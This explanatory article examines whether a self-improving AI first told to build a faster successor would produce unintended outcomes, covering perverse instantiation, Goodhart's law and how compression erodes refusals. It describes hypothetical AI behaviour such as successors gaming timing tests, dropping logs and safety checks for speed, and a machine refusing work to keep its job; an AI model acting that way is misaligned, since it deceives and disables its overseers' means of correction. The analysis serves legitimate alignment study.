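# Whether a self-improving AI told first to build a faster successor would produce unintended outcomes

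## What is the thought experiment, and where does it come from?

In this thought experiment, engineers have a capable AI system that can work on its own design, and they first tell it to build a faster version of itself. The question is whether this would lead to outcomes the engineers did not want, even though the instruction doesn't mention weapons, money or people. The instruction also looks prudent, since a faster system would do all its later work sooner. The thought experiment belongs to alignment theory, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. It addresses a narrow part of recursive self-improvement, a process in which each improved version of an AI system builds the next. Writers on AI have discussed that process since the late 1950s, mostly to ask how fast it would run and where it would stop.

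### The terms, and two readings of the goal

For example, a system might take ten seconds to answer each question about software. Its makers tell it to build a faster version. This is its first goal, meaning the goal a self-improving system receives before it changes its own design in any way. The system then writes a version that takes five seconds. That version is its successor, a term that covers both a separate program and the old program with some of its code rewritten.

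The makers have to give the system its goal in a form it can act on, called the specification. This might be an English sentence or a score, such as the average time taken to answer a hundred test questions. A score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the makers care about, which here is presumably getting the same useful answers in less time. Reward hacking is improving the score without delivering what the makers meant it to measure. For example, a successor that stored the answers to the hundred test questions and looked each one up in a millisecond would have an excellent score but would be no help with other questions.

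Much of the theory assumes a tidier kind of specification, a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number that the agent tries to make as high as it can. Here the function could be U = −T, where T is the successor's average time in seconds, so a five-second successor is worth −5 and a ten-second one −10. When the result is uncertain, the agent averages the numbers, weighting each by its probability. A redesign with an even chance of reaching two seconds or leaving the time at ten is therefore worth −6, and the agent prefers a guaranteed five seconds, worth −5. Anything that does not change T does not affect U, however much the makers care about it.

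A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For the agent with U = −T, a short running time is a final goal. Getting extra processors to test designs would be an instrumental goal.

"Build a faster version of yourself" can state two different goals. On the open-ended reading, speed is a final goal that the system pursues without end. A system that has reached a response time of five seconds has the same reason to try for four, and any successor that keeps the goal continues the work. On the single-task reading, the task is finished once one faster successor is running, and the system waits for its next instruction. A utility function for the single-task reading would give 1 to every outcome in which a successor answers in, say, five seconds or less, and 0 to every other outcome.

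The word "first" suggests that the makers intend a task with an end, since they plan to ask for other things afterwards and an open-ended task has no natural point at which to do so. But the system acts on the specification, and if its score rises with every millisecond saved, the task is open-ended regardless of what the makers intended.

### From the docile machine to seed AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) described most of the scenario in a research report for IBM. Once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought that this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The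 machine's first task in this scenario, designing a better machine, does not include that aim.

The most widely quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This inference has a gap, because a machine might beat every human designer and still be unable to improve on itself. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

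An article on Gizmodo remarks that people almost always leave out that proviso when they quote the paragraph. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) reprints the paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* but stops just before the proviso. It is the part that matters for anyone choosing a first goal. Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before they could control it. He applied this condition to the first machine in the series, and a machine that wasn't docile would be unlikely to add docility later.

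Good also considered that a machine might refuse to cooperate, citing a science-fiction story in which a machine will not design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, because the machine could instead acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". That would remove its motive for refusing, but the improved machine might not stay docile, and Good was not complacent about this. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist J. M. Keynes, but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative. Vernor Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that such a machine would not be humankind's tool at all.

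In these early accounts the machine mostly designs other machines. A seed AI, by contrast, is a system whose builders intend it from the start to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky (1999), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: AI*, said he had invented the term. He had been using it for at least a year, since Yudkowsky (1998) announced a long, half-finished text called *Coding a Transhuman AI* and gave "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of its alternative titles. By his definition, a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or is intelligent enough to build new infrastructure with nanotechnology. This is close to the open-ended reading, because no instruction specifies how much improvement is enough.

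In the same message, Yudkowsky answered an early sceptical argument from Rob Harris, who held that engineers have to tell a system what to do, never what not to do, because no machine naturally does everything and then needs restraining. Harris thought the talk of a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis was "crap". Yudkowsky agreed with him about motives and said he was not worried about a nemesis either.

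Two years later, Yudkowsky (2001) had changed his tone. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, he wrote that the harm from failure could be arbitrarily large. He also described a story that a sceptic might use against any short definition of friendliness. The makers of an AI ask it to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and it converts the entire Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The story is an early example similar to the single-task reading, because solving one problem is a task with an end. All the harm comes from the means the AI uses. Yudkowsky answered that people recognise the outcome as unfriendly because they bring a great deal of unstated judgement to it, and that an AI that fully understood that judgement might not need a compromise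 in its design.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the worry about means, building on two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. The paper's examples of final goals are counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi, and making as many paperclips as possible. It treats self-improvement only as a means to ends like these. At least one popular account credits the paper with the example of an AI whose primary goal is "self-improve your capabilities", but the paper contains no such example. The closest it comes to describing a faster successor is a remark that a software agent might value more efficient algorithms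 because they would make its mental functions run faster on the same hardware.

An agent that speeds itself up in order to count sand has a reason to stop when more speed would no longer be worth the effort. Bostrom allows for this, noting that better technology takes resources and that an agent may do better with less intelligence when intelligence takes many resources to acquire. If speed is itself the final goal, the agent has no other goal to weigh against it. Bostrom's argument about shared instrumental goals may well apply to that case, since he meant it to cover a wide range of final goals, but he does not apply it there himself. He also does not assume that a limited goal is safe. In a footnote, he describes an agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was built to make and keeps acquiring resources in order to check them.

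Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "seed AI" and credits it to Yudkowsky. The book presents the seed AI as a variation on Alan Turing's "child machine", a simple program that its makers would educate instead of programming an adult mind directly.

### Why the first goal would matter more than later ones

Good's 1959 report defines learning in a way that helps to show why the order of goals matters. An organization with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in ways that tend to improve it. The method of modifying is itself a procedure, of "type II", which the organization can also learn to improve, and so on at higher levels. Everything in this scheme may change except the aim, which determines what counts as an improvement.

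Suppose a question-answering system's first goal is to build a faster successor. It compares possible changes to its design and keeps those that shorten its running time. The system spends four of its ten seconds rereading each request for exceptions and conditions, so it leaves that step out of the successor. Its makers then tell the successor to delete the old files except those the auditors need, and it deletes them all. The second instruction was sound, but in pursuing the first goal the system had removed the step its successor needed to follow it correctly.

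An ordinary mistake in an instruction is easier to repair than a mistake in a self-improving AI's first goal. If a system misreads an instruction or takes it too literally but does not change itself, its makers can see the bad result, explain what they meant, and have it try again. A mistake in the first goal may damage the system's ability to understand the correction. The seed AI entry on LessWrong, a community site on rationality and AI, similarly describes "adequate starting conditions" as the key to a successful takeoff.

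The argument is weaker if the makers keep a copy of the old system and notice the fault in time, because they can then go back to it, and the first goal matters no more than later ones. The first goal is also not the first influence on the system. A present-day language model goes through long training before anyone gives it an instruction, and that training shapes how it interprets requests. Good training may lead the model to interpret "faster" as its makers intended, and any trouble caused by bad training begins before the first goal is given.

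### How near practice is

Good assumed that each machine could improve on the last. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treats this as an open problem about returns on investment and illustrates it with a number from nuclear physics, k. In a pile of uranium, k is roughly the number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first man-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled about every two minutes. For a self-improving AI, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces.

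A value of k below 1 is quite possible. If w units of work on its own design bring an AI a gain of only log(w), then reinvesting the gain brings log(w + log(w)), and the series soon stops rising. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, it runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915. Under the open-ended reading, the system can get very far only if k is high enough, but the errand takes only one successful step because it calls for just one faster successor.

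Parts of the loop already run inside AI companies. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI Builds Itself*, reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Reviewing that code has become a bottleneck. Running a piece of research involves more than writing code, and the company measures it separately. Anthropic (September 2026) put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so both the company and its models were assessing their own work.

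Even so, Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) found that the feedback loop does not yet sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's terms, k is still below 1. On that evidence, no present system could carry out the open-ended instruction through successive generations without people to keep the work going. A single, limited task is much closer to current practice, since an engineer who asks a model to speed up the code that will train its replacement has already given it a small version of the first goal.

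## What does "build a faster version of yourself" leave unsaid?

An engineer who asks for a faster program has many conditions in mind but usually states only one. "Build a faster version of yourself" requires only that the successor take less time than the system that built it. The instruction leaves at least six other things unspecified, and each omission allows an outcome that meets the instruction as worded but isn't what the engineer intended.

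### Six gaps

The word "faster" does not specify which tasks should take less time, or for whom. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compressed language models, timed a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model with its internal numbers stored less precisely. The delay on a request fell from 955 to 661 milliseconds, but the server could process about 8% less text per second. The copy would therefore seem faster to a single user but slower to the operator of a busy server. A successor could also halve the time it spends on arithmetic while doubling the time it spends on the software questions its makers actually ask.

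The instruction also doesn't limit how much accuracy the successor may lose. A successor could satisfy it by answering every question with "I don't know", which takes very little time.

The makers have not said whose hardware and money the system may use, either. It could become faster by splitting each question among a hundred rented machines at the makers' expense, leaving its program otherwise unchanged.

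Habits and safeguards take time too, so a faster successor could stop writing the log that its makers use to trace mistakes, or stop asking for confirmation before it deletes a file.

If nobody specifies who judges the successor's speed, the system may time it itself, using questions it chose and a clock it can edit. The instruction also leaves unclear whether the system should build one faster successor or keep building them. If one is enough, a successor that is faster by an unnoticeable millisecond complies. An open-ended project would also comply, even if no version is used for work before a faster one replaces it.

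Most of these outcomes are disappointing rather than dangerous, and sensible makers would catch several of them on the first day. They could then add conditions, such as the same hardware, a full log, and at least 95% of the old accuracy on a thousand test questions. But each condition has gaps of its own. For instance, the successor that stores its test answers would meet the accuracy condition.

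### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general problem "perverse instantiation". According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, the AI does what its makers asked, but the best way to do it is destructive and they did not foresee it. An article from IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, retells Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The makers expect jokes, but the AI paralyses people's faces into a permanent grin. Each repair excludes only the methods that somebody has thought of, so if the makers rule out direct interference with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

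The same argument applies to speed. The makers also care about accuracy, cost, caution and willingness to stop when told, but the specification mentions only running time. Many of these other features take time to provide, so the system can improve its score by dropping them. For the agent with U = −T, a safety check that adds a millisecond lowers U by 0.001, even if the check prevents a disaster every year. U does not include the disaster, so the agent removes the check even without any hostility.

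The IEET article quotes Yudkowsky's point that correctly dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number does not connect you to somebody who is 90% similar to him. He thinks human values have several dimensions where losing just one would remove almost all the value of the outcome. Only some omissions seem this serious for a faster successor. A successor that lost its accuracy would be useless even if it kept everything else, but one that was accurate and cautious but curt would have lost very little.

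The argument also applies only where keeping a feature would make the system slower. A polite tone that takes no extra time can survive, even though it doesn't improve the score. How much is lost also depends heavily on how widely the system searches. An engineer who picks the fastest of three reviewed designs loses little, because all three already have the features she forgot to mention. A search through millions of designs will include many that lack those features.

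Richard Loosemore, whose criticism the IEET article mentions, objects that the whole argument assumes a particular kind of AI system, which developers need not build. A language model given the instruction in English might supply the missing conditions itself. Bostrom answers that an AI can know what its makers meant without having the goal of doing it. The next section considers whether a system able to redesign itself would fill the gaps correctly.

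### Goodhart's law in four forms

A gap between the score and the intention can cause trouble even in ordinary systems. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is usually paraphrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

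Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Suppose the system times a thousand candidate designs once each and keeps the fastest. The winner is probably both good and lucky, perhaps because the machine was otherwise idle during its test. The measured gain in speed is the true gain plus an error. If the true gain and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same variance, the expected true gain is half the measured one, so a design that appears to save two seconds will save about one. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since anyone who knows how large the errors tend to be can correct for them.

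The correction is less reassuring when errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) applies the same equation to different kinds of error. The law has only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if errors follow a power law and their extreme values are more common than the goal's, the relationship reverses among the best scores, where a better score goes with a worse result. Timing software can make errors like this. If a design crashes as it loads, the software might record a time of zero, which no working design can beat.

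Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Among designs that answer in five to ten seconds, the fastest may well be the best engineered, but the only designs that answer in under a hundredth of a second may be ones that do not process the question.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are usually correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Language models with fewer weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, usually run faster. A system might therefore count the weights that are not zero and treat a low count as a sign of speed. But when von Rad and colleagues set half the weights of their 8-billion-parameter model to zero, the model processed only about 2% more text per second, because the processor still had to process the zeros. Arranging the same number of zeros in a regular pattern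 that the processor could exploit raised the speed by about 72%.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately games the measure. A candidate successor might detect that it is in a timing test, skip most of its work, and return to its usual pace afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not test this form because its models were too weak to attempt it. A later section describes what more capable systems have done.

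### Is speed the harmless case?

A natural objection is that speed is the one improvement that changes nothing else. A program moved to a chip that runs twice as fast still produces the same output for every input, only in half the time, and it keeps all of its checks and refusals. A first goal of "become more persuasive" would give the makers an obvious reason to worry, but a faster chip does not.

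The objection is right about any program that does not depend on the clock, but many programs do depend on it. A chess program with ten seconds for each move examines more positions on a faster chip, so it plays different moves. A language model allowed to reason until a deadline would also give different answers.

A faster successor may do far more damage even if its outputs stay the same, because the people around it do not speed up too. Suppose somebody needs thirty seconds to notice a harmful series of actions and press a stop button. A system that takes one action per second will have taken thirty by then, and a successor that is a hundred times faster will have taken three thousand.

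A more basic problem with the objection is that makers who only wanted a faster chip could buy one and wouldn't need a self-improving AI. They ask the system for a faster version of itself because they hope it will find improvements in its own design, and many of those improvements change the function.

### What faster neural networks keep

Most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding very large sets of weights. A language model does this once for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and each new token becomes part of the next input. The table lists four common ways to make such a network faster.

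| Method | What engineers change | What stays exactly the same | What stays the same only on average, if at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better kernels | The low-level code that does the arithmetic on the chip | The weights and the formula | The last digits of each result, and sometimes the wording of the answer |
| Quantization | The precision of the weights, by rounding each to one of a few values | The arrangement of the layers | The answers, including refusals |
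| Pruning | The size of the network, by removing weights or whole layers | In the simplest methods, the remaining weights | Abilities and behaviour |
| Distillation | The network itself, by training a smaller one to imitate it | Nothing | The outputs that the training compares |

A better kernel is the closest of these to a faster chip. It does the same calculation with fewer memory accesses, or in a different order. The order of an addition can change the result because computers round after every step. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes after that may differ.

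Such changes seem to have little effect on how often a model behaves in a given way. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) ran the same weights in two software packages and counted how often two small chat models complied with harmful requests. The rates differed by 2.5 and 0.8 percentage points, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that the models behave identically in both packages.

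### Quantization and refusals

Kaya mainly studied quantization to four bits, which rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size. The study compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. In one test, each model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue the reply. In another, it received 400 jailbreak prompts, requests worded to get around a model's refusals, and wrote the whole reply itself. An AI judge labelled the results.

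The changes went in opposite directions. When the reply had already begun, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued it harmfully in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original. One person's labels gave a larger rise of 19 points, but with a wide margin of error. On the jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0%. It also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

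Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Shuffled and random errors raised the rates in some cases and lowered them in others, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the direction of the estimated effect. The change in refusals therefore depends on exactly how a particular copy's weights are rounded. Copies with eight bits per weight show what "the same on average" can mean: they reworded most of their replies in the first test, but their rate of harmful replies did not change significantly.

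*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger losses. It tested 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, writing quality improved or stayed within two points of the original model's, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points as its refusals fell by 68. A system that selected successors by speed and quality could easily have chosen that copy. The result depends on AI judges and small models, and several milder formats changed refusals by less than 3 points, as scored by the AI judge.

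An average can hide losses of this kind. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, concluded that quantization largely preserves trustworthiness. When they made a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B with a method called AWQ, its overall score fell only from 66.1% to 65.7%, but its robustness score fell by five points and its fairness score rose by eight. Their four categories did not include refusing harmful requests. In Kadadekar's study, an AWQ copy of the same model lost 62 points on refusal.

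### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes parts of the network. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. They also lost almost all their ability to do mathematics or call software tools. Retraining restored part of what they had lost.

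One of these retraining runs is a small, real example of a score that misses something its users may care about. A planning program chose the mixture of training data with the highest predicted total score across six abilities, including safety. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it assigned no data to safety. The retrained model refused 50% of unsafe prompts, down from 97% for the original, yet its safety score was 99% of the original's. This happened because the score averaged refusals of unsafe prompts with helpful answers to harmless ones, and the new model refused almost no harmless prompts, while the original had refused about half. Some makers would prefer the new model for that reason, but the safety score alone doesn't show how differently the two models behave.

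Dhoka and colleagues did not measure how much speed their pruning gained, but von Rad and colleagues did measure speed. Their fastest model was made by removing half of the original's layers, then training what remained to imitate the original. It processed nearly twice as much text per second. It kept 92% of the original's score on tests of knowledge and 86% on safety, but only 62% on privacy, 49% on following instructions and 47% on reasoning. Across 17 combinations of model and method, how much performance a model kept was practically uncorrelated with how much safety it kept (−0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They suggest that Goodhart's law explains why knowledge survives so well, because developers of compression methods have long judged their work by tests of knowledge.

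Distillation goes further, because it trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of the old one, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) describes this as a "lossy projection". If distillation succeeds, the student scores about as well as the teacher on the main test. But it may not match the teacher on another capability, such as knowing when to refuse, if neither the training nor the test covered it. This is similar to the argument about perverse instantiation, except that nothing has to search for a loophole, because the training places no constraint on whatever it does not compare.

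*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Each then learned from a larger model in the same family, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The small Gemma model had complied with 16% of the harmful requests in a test called SORRY-Bench. After this training it complied with 51%, while its score for following ordinary instructions improved.

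The Gemma student's rate reached only 19% when Budathoki and colleagues left out the special markers that normally show who is speaking in a chat, a detail few people would think to mention in a first goal. Distillation itself may not be the main cause of the rise, since ordinary training on the same data, with the markers but no teacher, raised the rate to 53%. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants a faster successor, because the student loses its refusals either way.

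Other studies show that distillation can also help. When Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate a 7-billion-parameter one, its scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness all rose by between one and three points. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports mixed effects for models that learned from a teacher trained to reason step by step. In one privacy test, the students leaked information in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for ordinary instruction-trained models, but their rate of stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts rose from 4.9% to 10.5%. A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which students picked up a teacher's hidden traits from training data unrelated to those traits.

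DeepSeek has released smaller models that learned from its large reasoning model, R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1's training included a stage with 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but DeepSeek documented no such stage for the smaller models. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared several of the smaller models before and after they learned from R1. Afterward they reasoned better, but they were slightly worse at identifying risky content and less reliable at refusing risky questions. With extra safety training, they did better than the original models on both tasks. To fix the problem, people had to test for refusals and then train for them, and the instruction "build a faster version of yourself" mentions neither step.

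## Would a system able to redesign itself understand what was meant?

A common objection to stories of perverse instantiation is that a machine clever enough to redesign itself would know without being told, as a competent engineer does, that a faster program should still give correct answers. If the objection holds, most of the gaps in the instruction "build a faster version of yourself" do no harm, because the system would fill them as its makers would.

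### The objection

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early version of this objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to value smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In a public debate, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell objected in the same way to the scenario of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and eliminates humanity. *The partial fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her name for the mistake, "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence", and treats it as a central point of disagreement between people who worry about AI and people who don't.

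The objection is stronger for self-redesign than for most other tasks. To improve its own design, a system has to know what its parts are for. If it knows that one step catches the exceptions in a request, it presumably also knows that its makers want it to catch exceptions.

Loosemore (2014) developed the objection at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is an AI whose goal is to maximize human pleasure, so it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that no intelligent system could trust its own reasoning enough to do this. It would know that its concepts have blurred edges, that its knowledge goes out of date, and that it cuts some searches short for lack of time. So when its programmers protest that they didn't mean the drip, it has evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. The story works only if the AI answers "I don't care". Loosemore calls the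 certainty behind that answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks it contradicts what the AI knows about itself. By the same argument, a system about to delete a safety check to save a millisecond would foresee the objections and suspect that it had misread "faster".

Loosemore also suggests "checking code", a part of the program that compares the AI's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Programmers call this kind of instruction "do what I mean". Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking. His objection holds if the rule is "ask first", which restricts what the AI may do, but not if the rule is "make the programmers satisfied",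 which only names a result for the AI to bring about.

Loosemore's boldest claim is that even a badly designed AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the paper, says the redesign would make the AI less unstable and "(probably) safer".

### Knowing and caring

In "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (2013), Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He agreed that a superintelligent AI would know what people meant by their instructions but, like Bostrom, argued that this knowledge might not affect its choices.

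The agent with U = −T, which drops a safety check to save a millisecond, need not be contradicting itself. Suppose it is 99% sure that its makers would object, and would revise that figure given new evidence. It saves the same millisecond whether the figure is 99% or 1%, so it drops the check either way. A protest would change the decision only if it were evidence about the running time. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gives Loosemore the same answer, that the AI would listen to the protests and understand them, but nobody programmed it to act on them.

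An agent can therefore accept that any of its beliefs may be wrong without doubting its goal. Engineers can build an agent that treats its stated goal as a fallible guide to what they want, and Loosemore's checking code is one way to try. But they have to build this in, along with the self-repair he predicts, because an agent that judges every redesign by its running time has no reason to choose one that attends more closely to its makers.

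Bensinger also argues that if the makers tell an early system to adopt their real intentions once it is clever enough to understand them, they must express that instruction in a form the system can act on before then. They would have to use whatever signs of a good intention they can already describe. If a sign is slightly wrong, the system develops towards the wrong target, and understanding the mistake later gives it no motive to correct it. The early system doesn't need much insight into people to begin improving itself, because the work requires skill at programming, and plenty of good programmers are poor judges of what other people want.

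The optimistic argument needs three premises:

1. A system that can greatly improve its own design can work out what its makers meant.
2. It can do this early enough for the makers to use its understanding when they set the goal.
3. A system that knows what its makers meant will act on it.

Loosemore accepts that a mature system would understand what its makers meant and would act on it, and he treats acting on that meaning as part of being a coherent intelligence. Timing hardly matters to him, since he expects a system to repair a bad goal later. Bensinger agrees that a mature system would understand, but he does not accept that it would understand early enough or that understanding would lead it to act on what was meant.

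Bensinger is right about the logic of that last step, because the agent with U = −T is a coherent counterexample, but this does not show that many real systems would resemble it. Loosemore complains that the frightening scenarios all assume an AI with explicit goal statements and a utility function, and that nobody has built such a system with human-level general ability. He prefers designs in which many small parts settle on a response by satisfying a large number of weak constraints, so that no single line states the goal. He counted people, of whom there were then about seven billion, as working examples of that design. Today's neural networks are also closer to that design than to the agent with U = −T.

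### What language models change

Language models have seriously weakened the point about order. Today's models can follow an ordinary request, including much of what it leaves unsaid, well before they can redesign themselves without help, so their makers can use that understanding when they choose the first goal.

Matthew Barnett made this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), pointing out that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model released that year, generally did what he intended and not what he literally asked. Nate Soares of MIRI had said in a 2017 talk that the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, was a pretty realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that. He also quoted Bensinger's concession that he and Yudkowsky had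 not predicted such skill with language so early, before AI could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had endorsed a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

Barnett claimed that people can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgment about as good as an average person's. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. On his view, the makers of a self-improving system could have a language model review each proposed successor and reject those they would not want.

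In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. Another commenter compared Barnett's proposal to a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. The program is short, but it does not make a powerful system obey the answer. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would know nothing about the decision and would be far too slow to consult every time. A language model can be part of the system and follow its reasoning, which makes it better suited to reviewing fast-moving design work. The makers must still ensure that the system accepts the reviewer's verdict, and a search through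 millions of designs will probably find some that the reviewer wrongly approves.

Yudkowsky's distinction is also harder to apply to a language model than to the agent with U = −T, whose goal anyone can read. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. Developers train a model first to predict text and then to give the kinds of answers they want, and both steps change the same weights. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences. But he doubted whether powerful models would care about them robustly, without also caring about something else, such as approval, and whether they would still care under much stronger optimisation. The compressed models in the previous section somewhat support this doubt, since rounding a model's weights or retraining it on harmless instructions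 was enough to change how often it refused harmful requests.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that people should not take comfort from today's models, because the experiments study existing systems while the pessimistic theory is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). This may be true of a system that runs its own research for years. It is much less convincing when a company asks a language model to speed up work on its replacement, because the system in question is then a present-day model.

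### How well models notice what nobody said

Understanding what a sentence says is easier than noticing what it leaves out. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested seven models with published weights on this question while varying the distance. They measured each model's preference as a score s, which is positive for walking and negative for driving. When the destination was a coffee shop, s fell as the distance grew, as it should. When it was a car wash, the models should have chosen to drive at every distance, but s followed almost the same curve, lowered by a roughly constant amount δ:

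s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ, where δ is negative.

The need to bring the car counted as one consideration among others. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that usually answered correctly, scored +0.9 in favour of walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Needing the car shifted that score by about −2.5, to −1.6, so the model chose to drive. The other six leaned so strongly towards walking short distances that the shift did not change their answer. The demand for speed in the first goal could outweigh other considerations in the same way as the short distance did. A system might register that its makers want a log and still remove it if that gained enough speed, though Li and colleagues did not test design decisions.

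They then gave ten models 100 pairs of everyday questions. An unstated constraint applies in one question of each pair, and a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes it in the other. A model that always picks the cautious option gets every question of the first kind right without noticing any constraint. The researchers therefore took the rate at which a model chose that option when the constraint was present and subtracted the rate when it was absent, which makes a perfect score 1.

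| | Cautious option, constraint present | Cautious option, constraint absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

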